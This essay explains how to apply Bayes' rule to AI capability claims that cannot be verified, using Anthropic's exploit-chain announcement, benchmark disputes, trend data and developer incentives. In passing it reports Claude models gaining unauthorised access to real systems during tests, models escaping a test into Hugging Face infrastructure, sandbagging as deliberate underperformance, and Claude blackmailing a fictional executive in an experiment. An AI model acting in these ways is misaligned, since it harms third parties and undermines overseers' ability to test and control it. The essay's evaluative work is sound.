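# How to update on AI capability claims that cannot be verified

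## What makes a capability claim unverifiable, and how Bayes' rule applies to it

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system can do a specified task under specified conditions. An example is the claim that a certain model, given a browser's source code and a day of computing time, can write a program that breaks into the browser. Anyone who has the model can settle such a claim by having it try the task. A claim is unverifiable if the evaluator, meaning whoever must form a belief about it, cannot test it directly by the time a belief or a decision is due. An unverifiable claim may still be true, and a later release may settle it, but governments and software companies often have to act sooner. The usual tool for revising a probability on new evidence is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory. Most of the work in applying it is deciding what the evidence is, because the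 arithmetic is easy.

Anthropic published a claim of this kind on 27 October 2026. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* describes how an unreleased internal research model found flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux and combined them into five attack chains, in which exploiting one flaw lets an attacker exploit the next. The Chrome chain used four flaws, starting with memory corruption in the browser's JavaScript engine and ending with code running outside the sandbox, the isolated environment that limits what a web page can access. In the demonstration, a Mac user loaded a page and the Calculator opened.

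Outsiders can check some of this. By the company's count, reported in Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, Google assigned 62 CVE identifiers (tracking numbers for recognised vulnerabilities) to the Chrome findings and had patched them all by version 156. Google's release notes credit Anthropic's researchers and Claude with some of the fixes, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026). The evidence is less complete for Android, where another outlet, The Hacker News, could not find the fix in public records.

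Outsiders can't check how much of the work the model did without the researchers' help. TuttoTech, an Italian technology site, pointed out in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company had neither named the model nor described every stage, and that the model built the Chrome chain after some initial directions. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* added that there was no sign that anyone had independently repeated the work. Anthropic's phrase "little to no user interaction" refers to how many clicks the attack needs from the victim, not how much the researchers helped the model. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic ended with a separate assertion that anyone can now develop such exploits without human intervention. The claim to evaluate is therefore that the model can find flaws in major software and chain them into working attacks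 with no specialist guiding it.

### Four obstacles to testing

The simplest obstacle is lack of access, which ends if Anthropic releases the model or lets outside testers use it. Other obstacles can remain after a release.

Some capability claims cannot be tested directly because the test would be too dangerous. To find out whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, for example, someone would have to let an amateur try. For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses proxy tasks, such as whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. A good score doesn't settle the question, since a person can know the steps and still fail to carry them out in the lab. Tests that look contained can also do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July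 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had looked for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated test and got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anyone testing a claim about attack skills has to contain a model that, if the claim is true, may be able to escape.

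A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, for example by remembering the answers. In a different Anthropic study, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers gave models the unpatched source code of four open-source projects with 21 known bugs and had them search for the bugs. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 (71%). The researchers also asked each model about the bugs without supplying any code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, and at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards. Mythos 5.2 found five (56%) of the nine bugs that no model recognised, though nine is a small sample and those bugs may be harder to find. The models ranked in the same order on those nine, with Opus 4.5 finding one and Sonnet 4.5 none.

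Gaming can also lower a score. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a capability test, which gives a highly capable system a low score.

Some abilities become apparent only when many people use a system for tasks that no tester thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that people often discover unexpected capabilities after deployment, and that current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful one. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a system should be deployed before the best evidence is available.

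### "It can" and "it cannot"

Ruling out an ability is logically harder than establishing it. A system has an ability if it succeeds under some combination of prompt, tools and effort, so one genuine success is enough to prove it. Proving that the system lacks the ability would mean showing that every combination fails, which no finite number of failures can do because there is always a prompt that nobody tried.

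A success isn't "genuine" if it came from memory or if a specialist supplied the decisive hint. A single success proves only that the system can do the task at least once. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a stricter philosophical definition, on which a system has a capability when it would *reliably* succeed if it "tried". Showing that a system meets this definition takes repeated trials.

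A failed test is not decisive evidence about what a system could do "if it tried", because the failure may come from poor elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a capability optimally, so evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a system can do. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) makes the same assumption in its model of testing and treats the output as an estimate of a lower bound.

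Language models' mistakes in counting the letters in "strawberry" can be misleading evidence about whether they can count. A model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this to a limit of perception and concludes that, in general, a failure supports the absence of an ability only if there is no equally good explanation in which the ability is present. Failures still lower the probability that the model has the ability, but not to zero.

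### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

*H* is the claim, *¬H* is its denial, *E* is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". The prior is the probability of the claim before the evaluator sees the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The posterior odds are on the left of the equation, and the prior odds come right after the equals sign. The final fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

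Bayes' rule applies directly to test results. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is evidence for inferring a capability, but that people wrongly treat it as the capability itself. One of the models they take from educational testing provides the two probabilities the rule requires. The slip probability *s* is the chance that a test-taker who has the skill gets an item wrong. The guess probability *g* is the chance that a test-taker without the skill gets it right, by luck or a shortcut. A correct answer has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *s*)/*g*.

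The strength of a success as evidence depends heavily on *g*, as some invented numbers illustrate. On a four-option multiple-choice question, *g* is 0.25, so with *s* at 0.1, a correct answer has a ratio of 3.6. Hardly anyone produces a working browser exploit by luck, so *g* might be 0.001 for that task, and *s* might be as high as 0.5 because the task is hard. A success then has a ratio of 500, which raises a prior of 20% above 99%. A failure on the same task is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, since its ratio of about 0.5 lowers a 20% prior only to 11%.

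### The evidence is that the claimant said it

In the October case, the evaluator has a post on a company's website but no test result of this kind for the model working alone. *H* is "the model can do this without a specialist guiding it", and *E* is "Anthropic has said so". Treating *E* as if it were *H* means setting the denominator of the likelihood ratio to zero, which assumes that no developer would ever say this about a model that fell short.

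Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the claim is true. (All figures in this example are invented.) Of 100 developers in Anthropic's position, 20 would then have a model that fits the claim. If 90% of those 20 would publish the claim, there would be 18 true posts. If 60% of the other 80 would publish it too, there would be 48 false ones. So 18 of the 66 posts would be true, or about 27%. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and 0.375/1.375 is about 27%.

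If only 9% of the 80 publish, there are about 7 false posts against the same 18 true ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.09 = 10, which raises the odds to 2.5 and the posterior to 71%. The post, the prior and the behavior of developers with capable models are all unchanged. The posterior rises from 27% to 71% only because developers without such a model are less likely to publish.

*The Single Most Prevalent Misinterpretation of Bayes' Rule* points out that the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds only when the prior odds are even. With even prior odds, a ratio of 10 would make the claim ten times as likely to be true as false, a posterior probability of 91%.

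Estimating the bottom of the ratio requires some imagination. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that a person can't form a likelihood ratio without picturing each hypothesis's world in enough detail to reason inside it. The October claim could be false even if the flaws are real, Google patches all 62 of them, and the Calculator opens on the Mac. In that world, Anthropic's specialists chose which components to attack, abandoned the dead ends and told the model when it was getting close. That is more plausible than the version that is easy to picture, in which the company lied and made up the bugs.

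The patches are excellent evidence that the flaws existed, but they are nearly as probable if the team did most of the thinking as if the model worked alone. Their likelihood ratio for the absence of human help is therefore not far above 1. Because 62 is a lot of flaws for a team to find mostly by its own thinking, the number raises the ratio, but how far depends on how much specialist time went into the work, and *Anthropic* found the account incomplete on that point. The press coverage adds very little. The articles all describe the same post and, once it existed, would have appeared in either case, so an evaluator who treats each one as fresh evidence is counting the post several times.

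### Types, pooling and separating

The invented 60% and 9% stand for choices that developers make. In game theory, a claimant's type is a fact that the claimant knows about itself and the evaluator doesn't. Suppose there are two types of developer: strong ones, whose model does the job unaided, and weak ones, whose model needs a specialist. One in five is strong. Suppose also that a developer's profit is proportional to the probability the evaluator assigns to its being strong, so that it earns 10 units if the evaluator is certain and 2 units if the probability is 20%.

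Suppose first that the announcement is cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. Both types of developer announce, so the evaluator learns nothing and stays at 20%, and every developer gets a payoff of 2. If the evaluator takes silence as a sign of weakness, a silent developer gets 0, so no developer gains by staying silent. This is pooling, in which all types send the same message and its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. It is also an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no party gains by changing its strategy and beliefs follow Bayes' rule where it applies. The rule doesn't apply to silence here, because nobody stays silent and Bayes' rule cannot determine what to believe after an event of probability zero.

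Adding an outside test makes the announcement a costly signal, meaning that a weak developer loses more by sending it than a strong one does. A strong developer spends 2 units in staff time, earns 10 and comes out 8 ahead. A weak developer that bluffed would earn at most 10 and lose 15 when the test exposed it, so it stays silent. This outcome is called separating because the two types send different messages. The announcement raises the evaluator's probability that the developer is strong from 20% to 100%, and silence lowers it to zero.

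Most real claims probably fall between these two cases. If every strong developer announces, the likelihood ratio is one divided by the share of weak developers that also announce. The ratio is 1.5 if two in three weak developers announce, and 10 if one in ten do. Reading the announcement more closely won't reveal that share, because the weak developers that announce use the same words as the strong ones.

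## Stating the claim and setting a starting probability

The calculations so far used an invented prior of 20%. To set a real prior, an evaluator first needs a claim precise enough to be true or false, and few announcements contain one. "Our model can write an operating system" has no success rate, budget or date, so one person can give it a probability of 90% and another 10% without disagreeing about any fact.

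### Filling in the blanks

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists five fields that have to match before evidence about one thing supports a claim about another: the object (the exact system), the population (the tasks), the conditions, the outcome and the period. For a capability claim, the conditions are mostly tools, budget and human help, and the outcome has to include a success rate.

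The operating system is a real example. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relayed the company's account of an experiment. An engineer gave the model an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system. Over eight days the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, additional AI agents that each did part of the job. The result booted on a laptop and had disk and network drivers, file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer.

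A version that someone could test would be:

> Claude Fable 5.2, as available to paying customers in November 2026, can produce an operating system that boots on an ordinary laptop and saves files in at least half of attempts. In each attempt, it starts with a written brief and an empty folder, and it has 1,000 subagents for eight days, with nobody correcting its work.

The published story describes one run, so the evaluator has to supply the success rate. The evaluator also has to supply the budget. As a hypothetical example, if each subagent wrote a million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), the output alone would cost $40,000 at Fable 5.2's list price.

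The table below splits the story into several propositions, with invented probabilities. Each row adds a condition to the one above it, so the probability cannot rise from one row to the next.

| Proposition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 can produce an operating system that boots on a laptop, with whatever help the engineer gave | 97% |
| It can do so with nobody correcting or redirecting it | 55% |
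| It does so in at least half of attempts | 35% |
| It does so for a paying customer, for under $50,000 | 20% |
| It does equally well on most other software projects of that size | 10% |

The demonstration is almost enough to establish the claim in the top row, but a reader who concludes from it that AI can now build large software systems on its own has accepted the claim in the bottom row.

The same announcement contained an unrelated claim about biology. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model offered to approved organisations, had accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted (82%). A capsid is a protein shell that can deliver a gene therapy. If those 34 were a random sample of the capsids that biologists care about, a standard 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 66% to 92%. If Anthropic picked them because they looked tractable,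 we can infer little from the result about other capsids.

Even the name of the model can be ambiguous. Claude Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks that touch on biology or security, and in the tests for Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), two other Claude models took over when it refused. On SRE Bench, they helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with that help and 10.69% when Vals AI counted the assisted tasks as failures. The claim "Fable 5.1 scores 23%" is therefore true only of the three models together.

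Splitting an announcement into parts also shows whether anything connects them. A benchmark may support a claim about a model, and a separate study may support a claim about a product, with no evidence linking the two. Reynolds gives the example of companies that advertised their legal-research tools as hallucination-free, meaning the tools would not make things up. The companies based this claim on the tools' design, which has them look up documents before answering. A later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

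### What the trend predicts

Once the proposition is fixed, the progress of public models gives a prior that is independent of the announcement. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. With data from 1 September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On 19 November 2026 the trend line reaches 168.3, and Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model runs from 164.7 to 174.4.

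Suppose a developer announces that week that its new model scores 173. That is 4.7 points above the line, or about four months ahead of it, and inside the interval. The chance that a new record-setting model would score that high is somewhat more than 5%, so the claim is surprising but not absurd.

The comparison has to use the model's release date, because Epoch dates each model by its release and a developer may announce a model months earlier. If this model is due for release on 1 January 2027, the line will have reached 170.0 by then, and the claim is only three points above that.

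Most claims are about a specific task rather than an index score. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark, and some are so steep that a modest general improvement can produce a huge jump on one test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two models are 12.5 points apart on the ECI, which is less than a year of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low overall and still be very capable in its own field, so the index is little help in judging a model trained mainly to break into browsers.

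A second measure applies to long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and the stricter 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate instead. Neither measures how long the model itself runs. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) combined time horizons with general capability scores to predict a 16-hour horizon for Claude Mythos Preview before METR had measured it.

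*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A developer that claims success on four-week tasks is claiming to be two doublings, or about seven months, ahead of those models.

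Time horizon estimates are imprecise enough that a difference of seven months may not show. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its best estimate was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which spans more than two doublings. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of the models had changed.

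A more serious problem is that both measures rely on tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November and included work that calls for judgment (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR researchers, who found none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

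Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter time horizons on real work than the benchmarks imply. He also argues that, at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is good evidence of what employees get out of the models, but weaker evidence of what the models could do with careful elicitation, since an employee who gets a poor answer may just do the job by hand. An evaluator can take the trend in METR's chart at face value for a claim about passing tests, but should start well below it for a claim about replacing a researcher.

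### Why a bell curve is too confident

Assuming that the next model's score will follow a bell curve around the trend line, with the same spread as past models, can greatly understate the chance of a high score. The 13 record-setting models in Epoch's fit have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around the line, so a score of 173 in mid-November would be four standard deviations too high. A bell curve gives that a chance of roughly 1 in 40,000, while Epoch's own method gives it better than 1 in 20.

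The gap is so large because the shortcut treats the line as known. Epoch's scores are estimates (the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165), and a small error in the slope grows as the line extends past the last data point. Epoch therefore refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the data and combines the results. For the scatter around each line, it uses Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve and suits a sample as small as 13. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a later page, lists a best score of 173. Some of that may come from recalculating the index, since the page gives GPT-5.2 155 points, while the September data gave it 153.3.

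Even Epoch's interval assumes that the old trend continues, and sometimes it doesn't. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, scored 142.7 on the ECI. The trend line through ten models of the earlier kind predicted 134.3 for that month, with a 90% interval from 129 to 139. Based on how widely those ten models scattered around the line, a normal distribution would have put the chance of a score as high as o1's at about 1 in 50,000, and a t-distribution at about 1 in 600. Neither calculation could account for a change in training method, which is what had happened. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability for a break in the trend, and the ECI was one of the measures on which it found that progress had sped up.

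An evaluator can allow for a break explicitly. If *b* is the probability that something has broken the trend, the chance of reaching a level *L* is

$$P(\text{score}\ge L)=(1-b)\,P(\text{score}\ge L\mid \text{trend holds})+b\,P(\text{score}\ge L\mid \text{break})$$

A claimed score of 175 is just above the top of Epoch's interval, and we can give it a 4% chance if the trend holds. If we also assume a 10% chance that the trend breaks, and a 50% chance of reaching 175 if it does (both figures are invented), the total is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50%, or 8.6%. More than half of that comes from the possibility of a break. For claims far above the trend line, nearly all of the prior probability does, so there is little point in arguing about the exact shape of the tail. It is more useful to ask how often the field produces an advance like reasoning models.

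Public models may also be a poor guide to unreleased ones. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone one could argue that progress had kept a steady rate apart from a single step up, and that adding Anthropic's internal models rules that out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

### How earlier claims fared

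The other source of a starting probability is the record of claims that outsiders later checked. Some were false, including the claim that certain legal tools were hallucination-free. Another came in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online list of these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers, which is useful but is a different capability from solving the problems.

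In other cases, the developer may have reported its result correctly, but the outside test used a different version or set-up. OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 75% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Four months later, after OpenAI had released models under that name, Marcus reported in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate* that the ARC team's best stable result was 56%, from o3-medium. Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, took this as a reason for deep distrust, but some of his evidence is weaker than that conclusion requires. The team also tried the more powerful o3 (high), but it kept timing out and returned answers on fewer than half the tasks, so the team could not measure its ability on the full test. The released models may also have differed from the one in the demonstration. Even so, a customer who had paid for a model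 that scored 75% would have had a fair complaint.

Marcus also cites OpenAI's claim that o3-mini, a smaller model, scored 32% on FrontierMath, whereas Epoch measured 11%. OpenAI's figure was for the model with high reasoning effort and a Python tool to run code. Anyone who quoted the 32% without those conditions was making a different claim from OpenAI's.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case because it has two public scores on the same benchmark, and both are correct. At its launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's headline score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar environments, was 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that this score came from a "Provider Adapter" harness (the software that connects a model to a test). Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's neutral Standard harness. The higher score is the right one for judging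 what Astra can do with its maker's best support, and the lower is right for comparing it with a rival. A draft that OpenAI gave to journalists before the launch had 98.6%, but that difference hardly matters beside the 37-point gap between harnesses.

At launch, Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test, down from 12.2% for the previous model, and 51% on a test by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, down from 92%. The rate fell on both tests, but "Astra hallucinates 4% of the time" is true only of OpenAI's questions.

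Some claims held up when others tested them. OpenAI said that Astra used far fewer tokens on long tasks, and Artificial Analysis found that it used about a third as many as its predecessor on software engineering benchmarks, according to Live Science. Anthropic claimed in November that Fable 5.2 beat its rivals on many benchmarks, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the model ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index, with 65 points.

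Anthropic's claim about how fast its models were improving turned out to be slightly too low. The technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model put the pace at 1.7 times what it had been before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR then spent eleven weeks with access to the company's internal data and arrived at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR used Anthropic's own index, and the company removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR for much of it. In informal polls, employees had also guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave those guesses very little weight and pointed out that a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

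| Date of claim | Claim | Later check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | OpenAI: o3 scores 75% on ARC-AGI | Apr 2025: 56% from o3-medium; o3 (high) did not finish (Marcus) | Not reproduced; version may differ |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI: o3-mini scores 32% on FrontierMath | 2025: Epoch measured 11% (Marcus) | Not reproduced; set-up may differ |
| By 2025 | Vendors: legal-research tools are hallucination-free | 2025: hallucinations on over 17% of queries (Reynolds) | False |
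| Oct 2025 | OpenAI executive: GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Oct 2025: it had found existing solutions (Bloom) | False |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI: Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Sep 2026: 62.7% on the Standard harness (Live Science) | True of one set-up |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI: Astra's hallucination rate is 4.2% | Sep 2026: 51% on another test (Artificial Analysis) | True of one test; improvement confirmed |
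| Sep 2026 | OpenAI: Astra uses far fewer tokens on long tasks | Sep 2026: about a third as many on software engineering (Live Science) | Held up |
| By Nov 2026 | Anthropic: its models improve 1.7 times as fast as before | Nov 2026: METR estimated 1.9 (Infobae) | Held up; evidence mostly redacted |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 leads rivals on many benchmarks | Nov 2026: first on an independent index (PYMNTS) | Held up |

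Outsiders confirmed three of these nine claims as most readers would have understood them. The count could be as high as seven if a claim only has to be true of some version under some conditions. The base rate therefore depends on which proposition the evaluator wrote down, which for a customer or regulator is usually the stricter one.

### Which claims get checked

The nine cases are a small sample, and they weren't picked at random. People check claims that look suspicious, and journalists report the checks that embarrass someone. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers make 100 claims, of which 20 are false, and that outsiders check and publicise half of the false claims and a tenth of the true ones. The public record would then hold 10 false claims and 8 true ones. A reader who treated it as a random sample would think that 56% of claims are false, when the real figure is 20%.

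Selection can also make the record look too good. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed its private questions. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Developers also choose which results to publish. A claim about a model that is never released may go unchecked, so the record over-represents benchmark scores of released products, which are the claims a developer has most reason to get right.

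A more reliable record would start from the announcements. An evaluator could list every capability claim a developer made in a given quarter, write each one out in full, and check a year later how it turned out, with "nobody could check" as a possible result. Without such a list, the record is more useful for learning how claims go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

The prior from the trend is the probability that a model has the ability before anyone has announced anything, while the prior from the record is the probability that a claim is true once a developer has made it. The second prior already accounts for the announcement, so an evaluator who starts from it and then multiplies by a likelihood ratio for the announcement counts the announcement twice.

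An evaluator can still use each estimate to check the other. If the trend gives a claim 5% and the record suggests that 40% of similar claims hold up (invented figures again), the announcement would need a likelihood ratio of about 13 to raise the probability from 5% to 40%. An evaluator who thinks that ratio is too high has to lower the 40% or raise the 5%.

### Updates that an evaluator can see coming

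A prior also has to agree with what the evaluator expects to learn. If *E* is some future piece of evidence, such as an independent demonstration, then

$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\neg E)\,P(H\mid\neg E)$$

Today's probability is the average of the probabilities the evaluator might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose an evaluator gives 5% to the proposition that some public model will be able to chain browser flaws into a working attack without guidance by next November. Asked about the coming year, the same evaluator says that an independent demonstration is 60% likely and would raise the figure to 90%. Those answers cannot all stand. The demonstration alone contributes 0.6 × 90%, or 54%, so the probability today should be at least 54%, unless the evaluator thinks again about how likely the demonstration is or how convincing it would be. (The numbers are invented, but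 the pattern is common.)

A person's current probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Carlsmith, in an essay about people who become more worried about AI each time they try a new model, points out that nobody should therefore think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If a probability *p* has a chance *q* of growing to *k* times its size, that possibility alone contributes *q* × *k* × *p* to the average. Since the average is *p*, *q* cannot exceed 1/*k*.

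Carlsmith thinks the usual problem is that people accept intellectually that models will improve, but the improvement doesn't feel real until they have used a better model. An evaluator who expects a product launch to convince them of a capability claim should therefore ask what the launch will show that they can't already predict from the trend line.

The rule requires only that the expected change in a probability be zero. An evaluator can still know which way the probability will probably move, as long as a likely small change in one direction is balanced by an unlikely large change in the other. Suppose a claim can come true only if the developer releases the model, which is 90% likely, and that the claim would then have a 20% chance of being true. Its probability now is 18%. There is a 90% chance that this will rise to 20% and a 10% chance that it will drop to zero.

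METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, which gave many people reason to revise their views. Zvi wrote that anyone making a major update on the report was probably right to do so, but had made a mistake earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same thing. That is too strong as a general rule, because a report can contain a real surprise. Someone who had good reason to expect a 1.2x speedup should update a lot on seeing 1.9x. But Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5x or more six weeks before, in another model's documentation. Zvi's criticism does apply to people who read that and thought METR would probably confirm it, but still waited for METR before changing their minds.

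The same reasoning limits how much a debunking should count. After the Erdős announcement was debunked, an evaluator had good reason to think less of GPT-5's mathematics and of how carefully OpenAI checks its posts, but little reason to lower the odds that some model would solve an Erdős problem within a year. The best score on the ECI rose by 12 points between October 2025 and June 2026, close to what a linear trend would have predicted. By June, The Decoder was reporting that an OpenAI model had solved one of the problems and that Claude Mythos had too.

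## Judging what a developer's statement is worth

After setting a prior from the trend, an evaluator estimates how likely the developer would be to make the same announcement if the claim were false. That likelihood depends on what the developer gains if people believe the claim and what it loses if someone shows that the claim is false.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

The most obvious reason for a developer to overstate its model's abilities is money. A developer that is raising funds or selling subscriptions earns more if people think its model is stronger. It also finds it easier to hire researchers, who like to work on the best models. A developer can exaggerate even when the scores it reports are correct, by claiming more than they show. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often use results on GPQA, a respected set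 of science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning.

Developers also want to influence policy. In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude act as an email agent, and it blackmailed a fictional executive. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team as saying that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Claude did produce the blackmail, but if researchers chose the scenario for its effect on an audience, the result is poor evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

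Other incentives push a developer to understate a model's capabilities. The developer's own safety policy may require expensive safeguards once a model passes a capability threshold, and a regulator may impose duties at a similar point. A developer whose model is near the threshold therefore has a reason not to test it thoroughly.

Developers can also benefit from secrecy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal progress becomes visible to rivals only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the opposite case, where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and all slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

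A developer might exaggerate its capabilities to scare rivals off, or keep quiet about them to avoid spurring rivals on. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), an actor that learns it is far behind may drop out, while one that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability at the expense of safety. An evaluator therefore can't tell the direction of the bias just from knowing that there is a race.

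A statement's worth is easier to work out for a particular audience. Suppose a developer has to tell a regulator whether its model has crossed a costly threshold, and that 70% of developers whose model has crossed it would say so, as would 5% of those whose model has not. (All figures in this section's worked examples are invented.) An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 14 and raises a 20% prior to 78%. A denial has a ratio of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, and lowers the prior only to 7%. If the same company were telling investors about the same model, an admission would be weaker evidence than a denial.

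### Warnings of danger

People usually find a statement more credible when it hurts the speaker. A developer that calls its own model too dangerous to release invites regulation and gives up sales, so it seems unlikely to say this unless it is true. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes a prominent case. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not intend to release the model to the public because of its cybersecurity abilities.

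The usual reply is that the warning is also advertising. A claim that a model can break into most software alarms regulators but also attracts security agencies. An analysis from Fudan University argues that Anthropic has built a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. It says the company's red lines on military use earn it a reputation for responsibility while it sells to the US national-security market, for which it introduced a special line of models in June 2025. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that the labs have spent years warning about their technology while the business of building it has boomed.

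I think the reply is mostly right about announcements, although the boom shows only that warnings haven't put customers off. Withholding a model costs a developer with a strong model much more revenue than one with a mediocre model, which few people would have bought anyway. A costly signal of strength has to cost the stronger developer less, so the lost revenue doesn't make withholding better evidence than a warning.

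When a developer lets outsiders use a model, they may find out that it is ordinary. Anthropic gave a selected group of technology partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. If those partners are free to say what they found, their access is better evidence for Anthropic's capability claim than the decision to withhold the model from everyone else.

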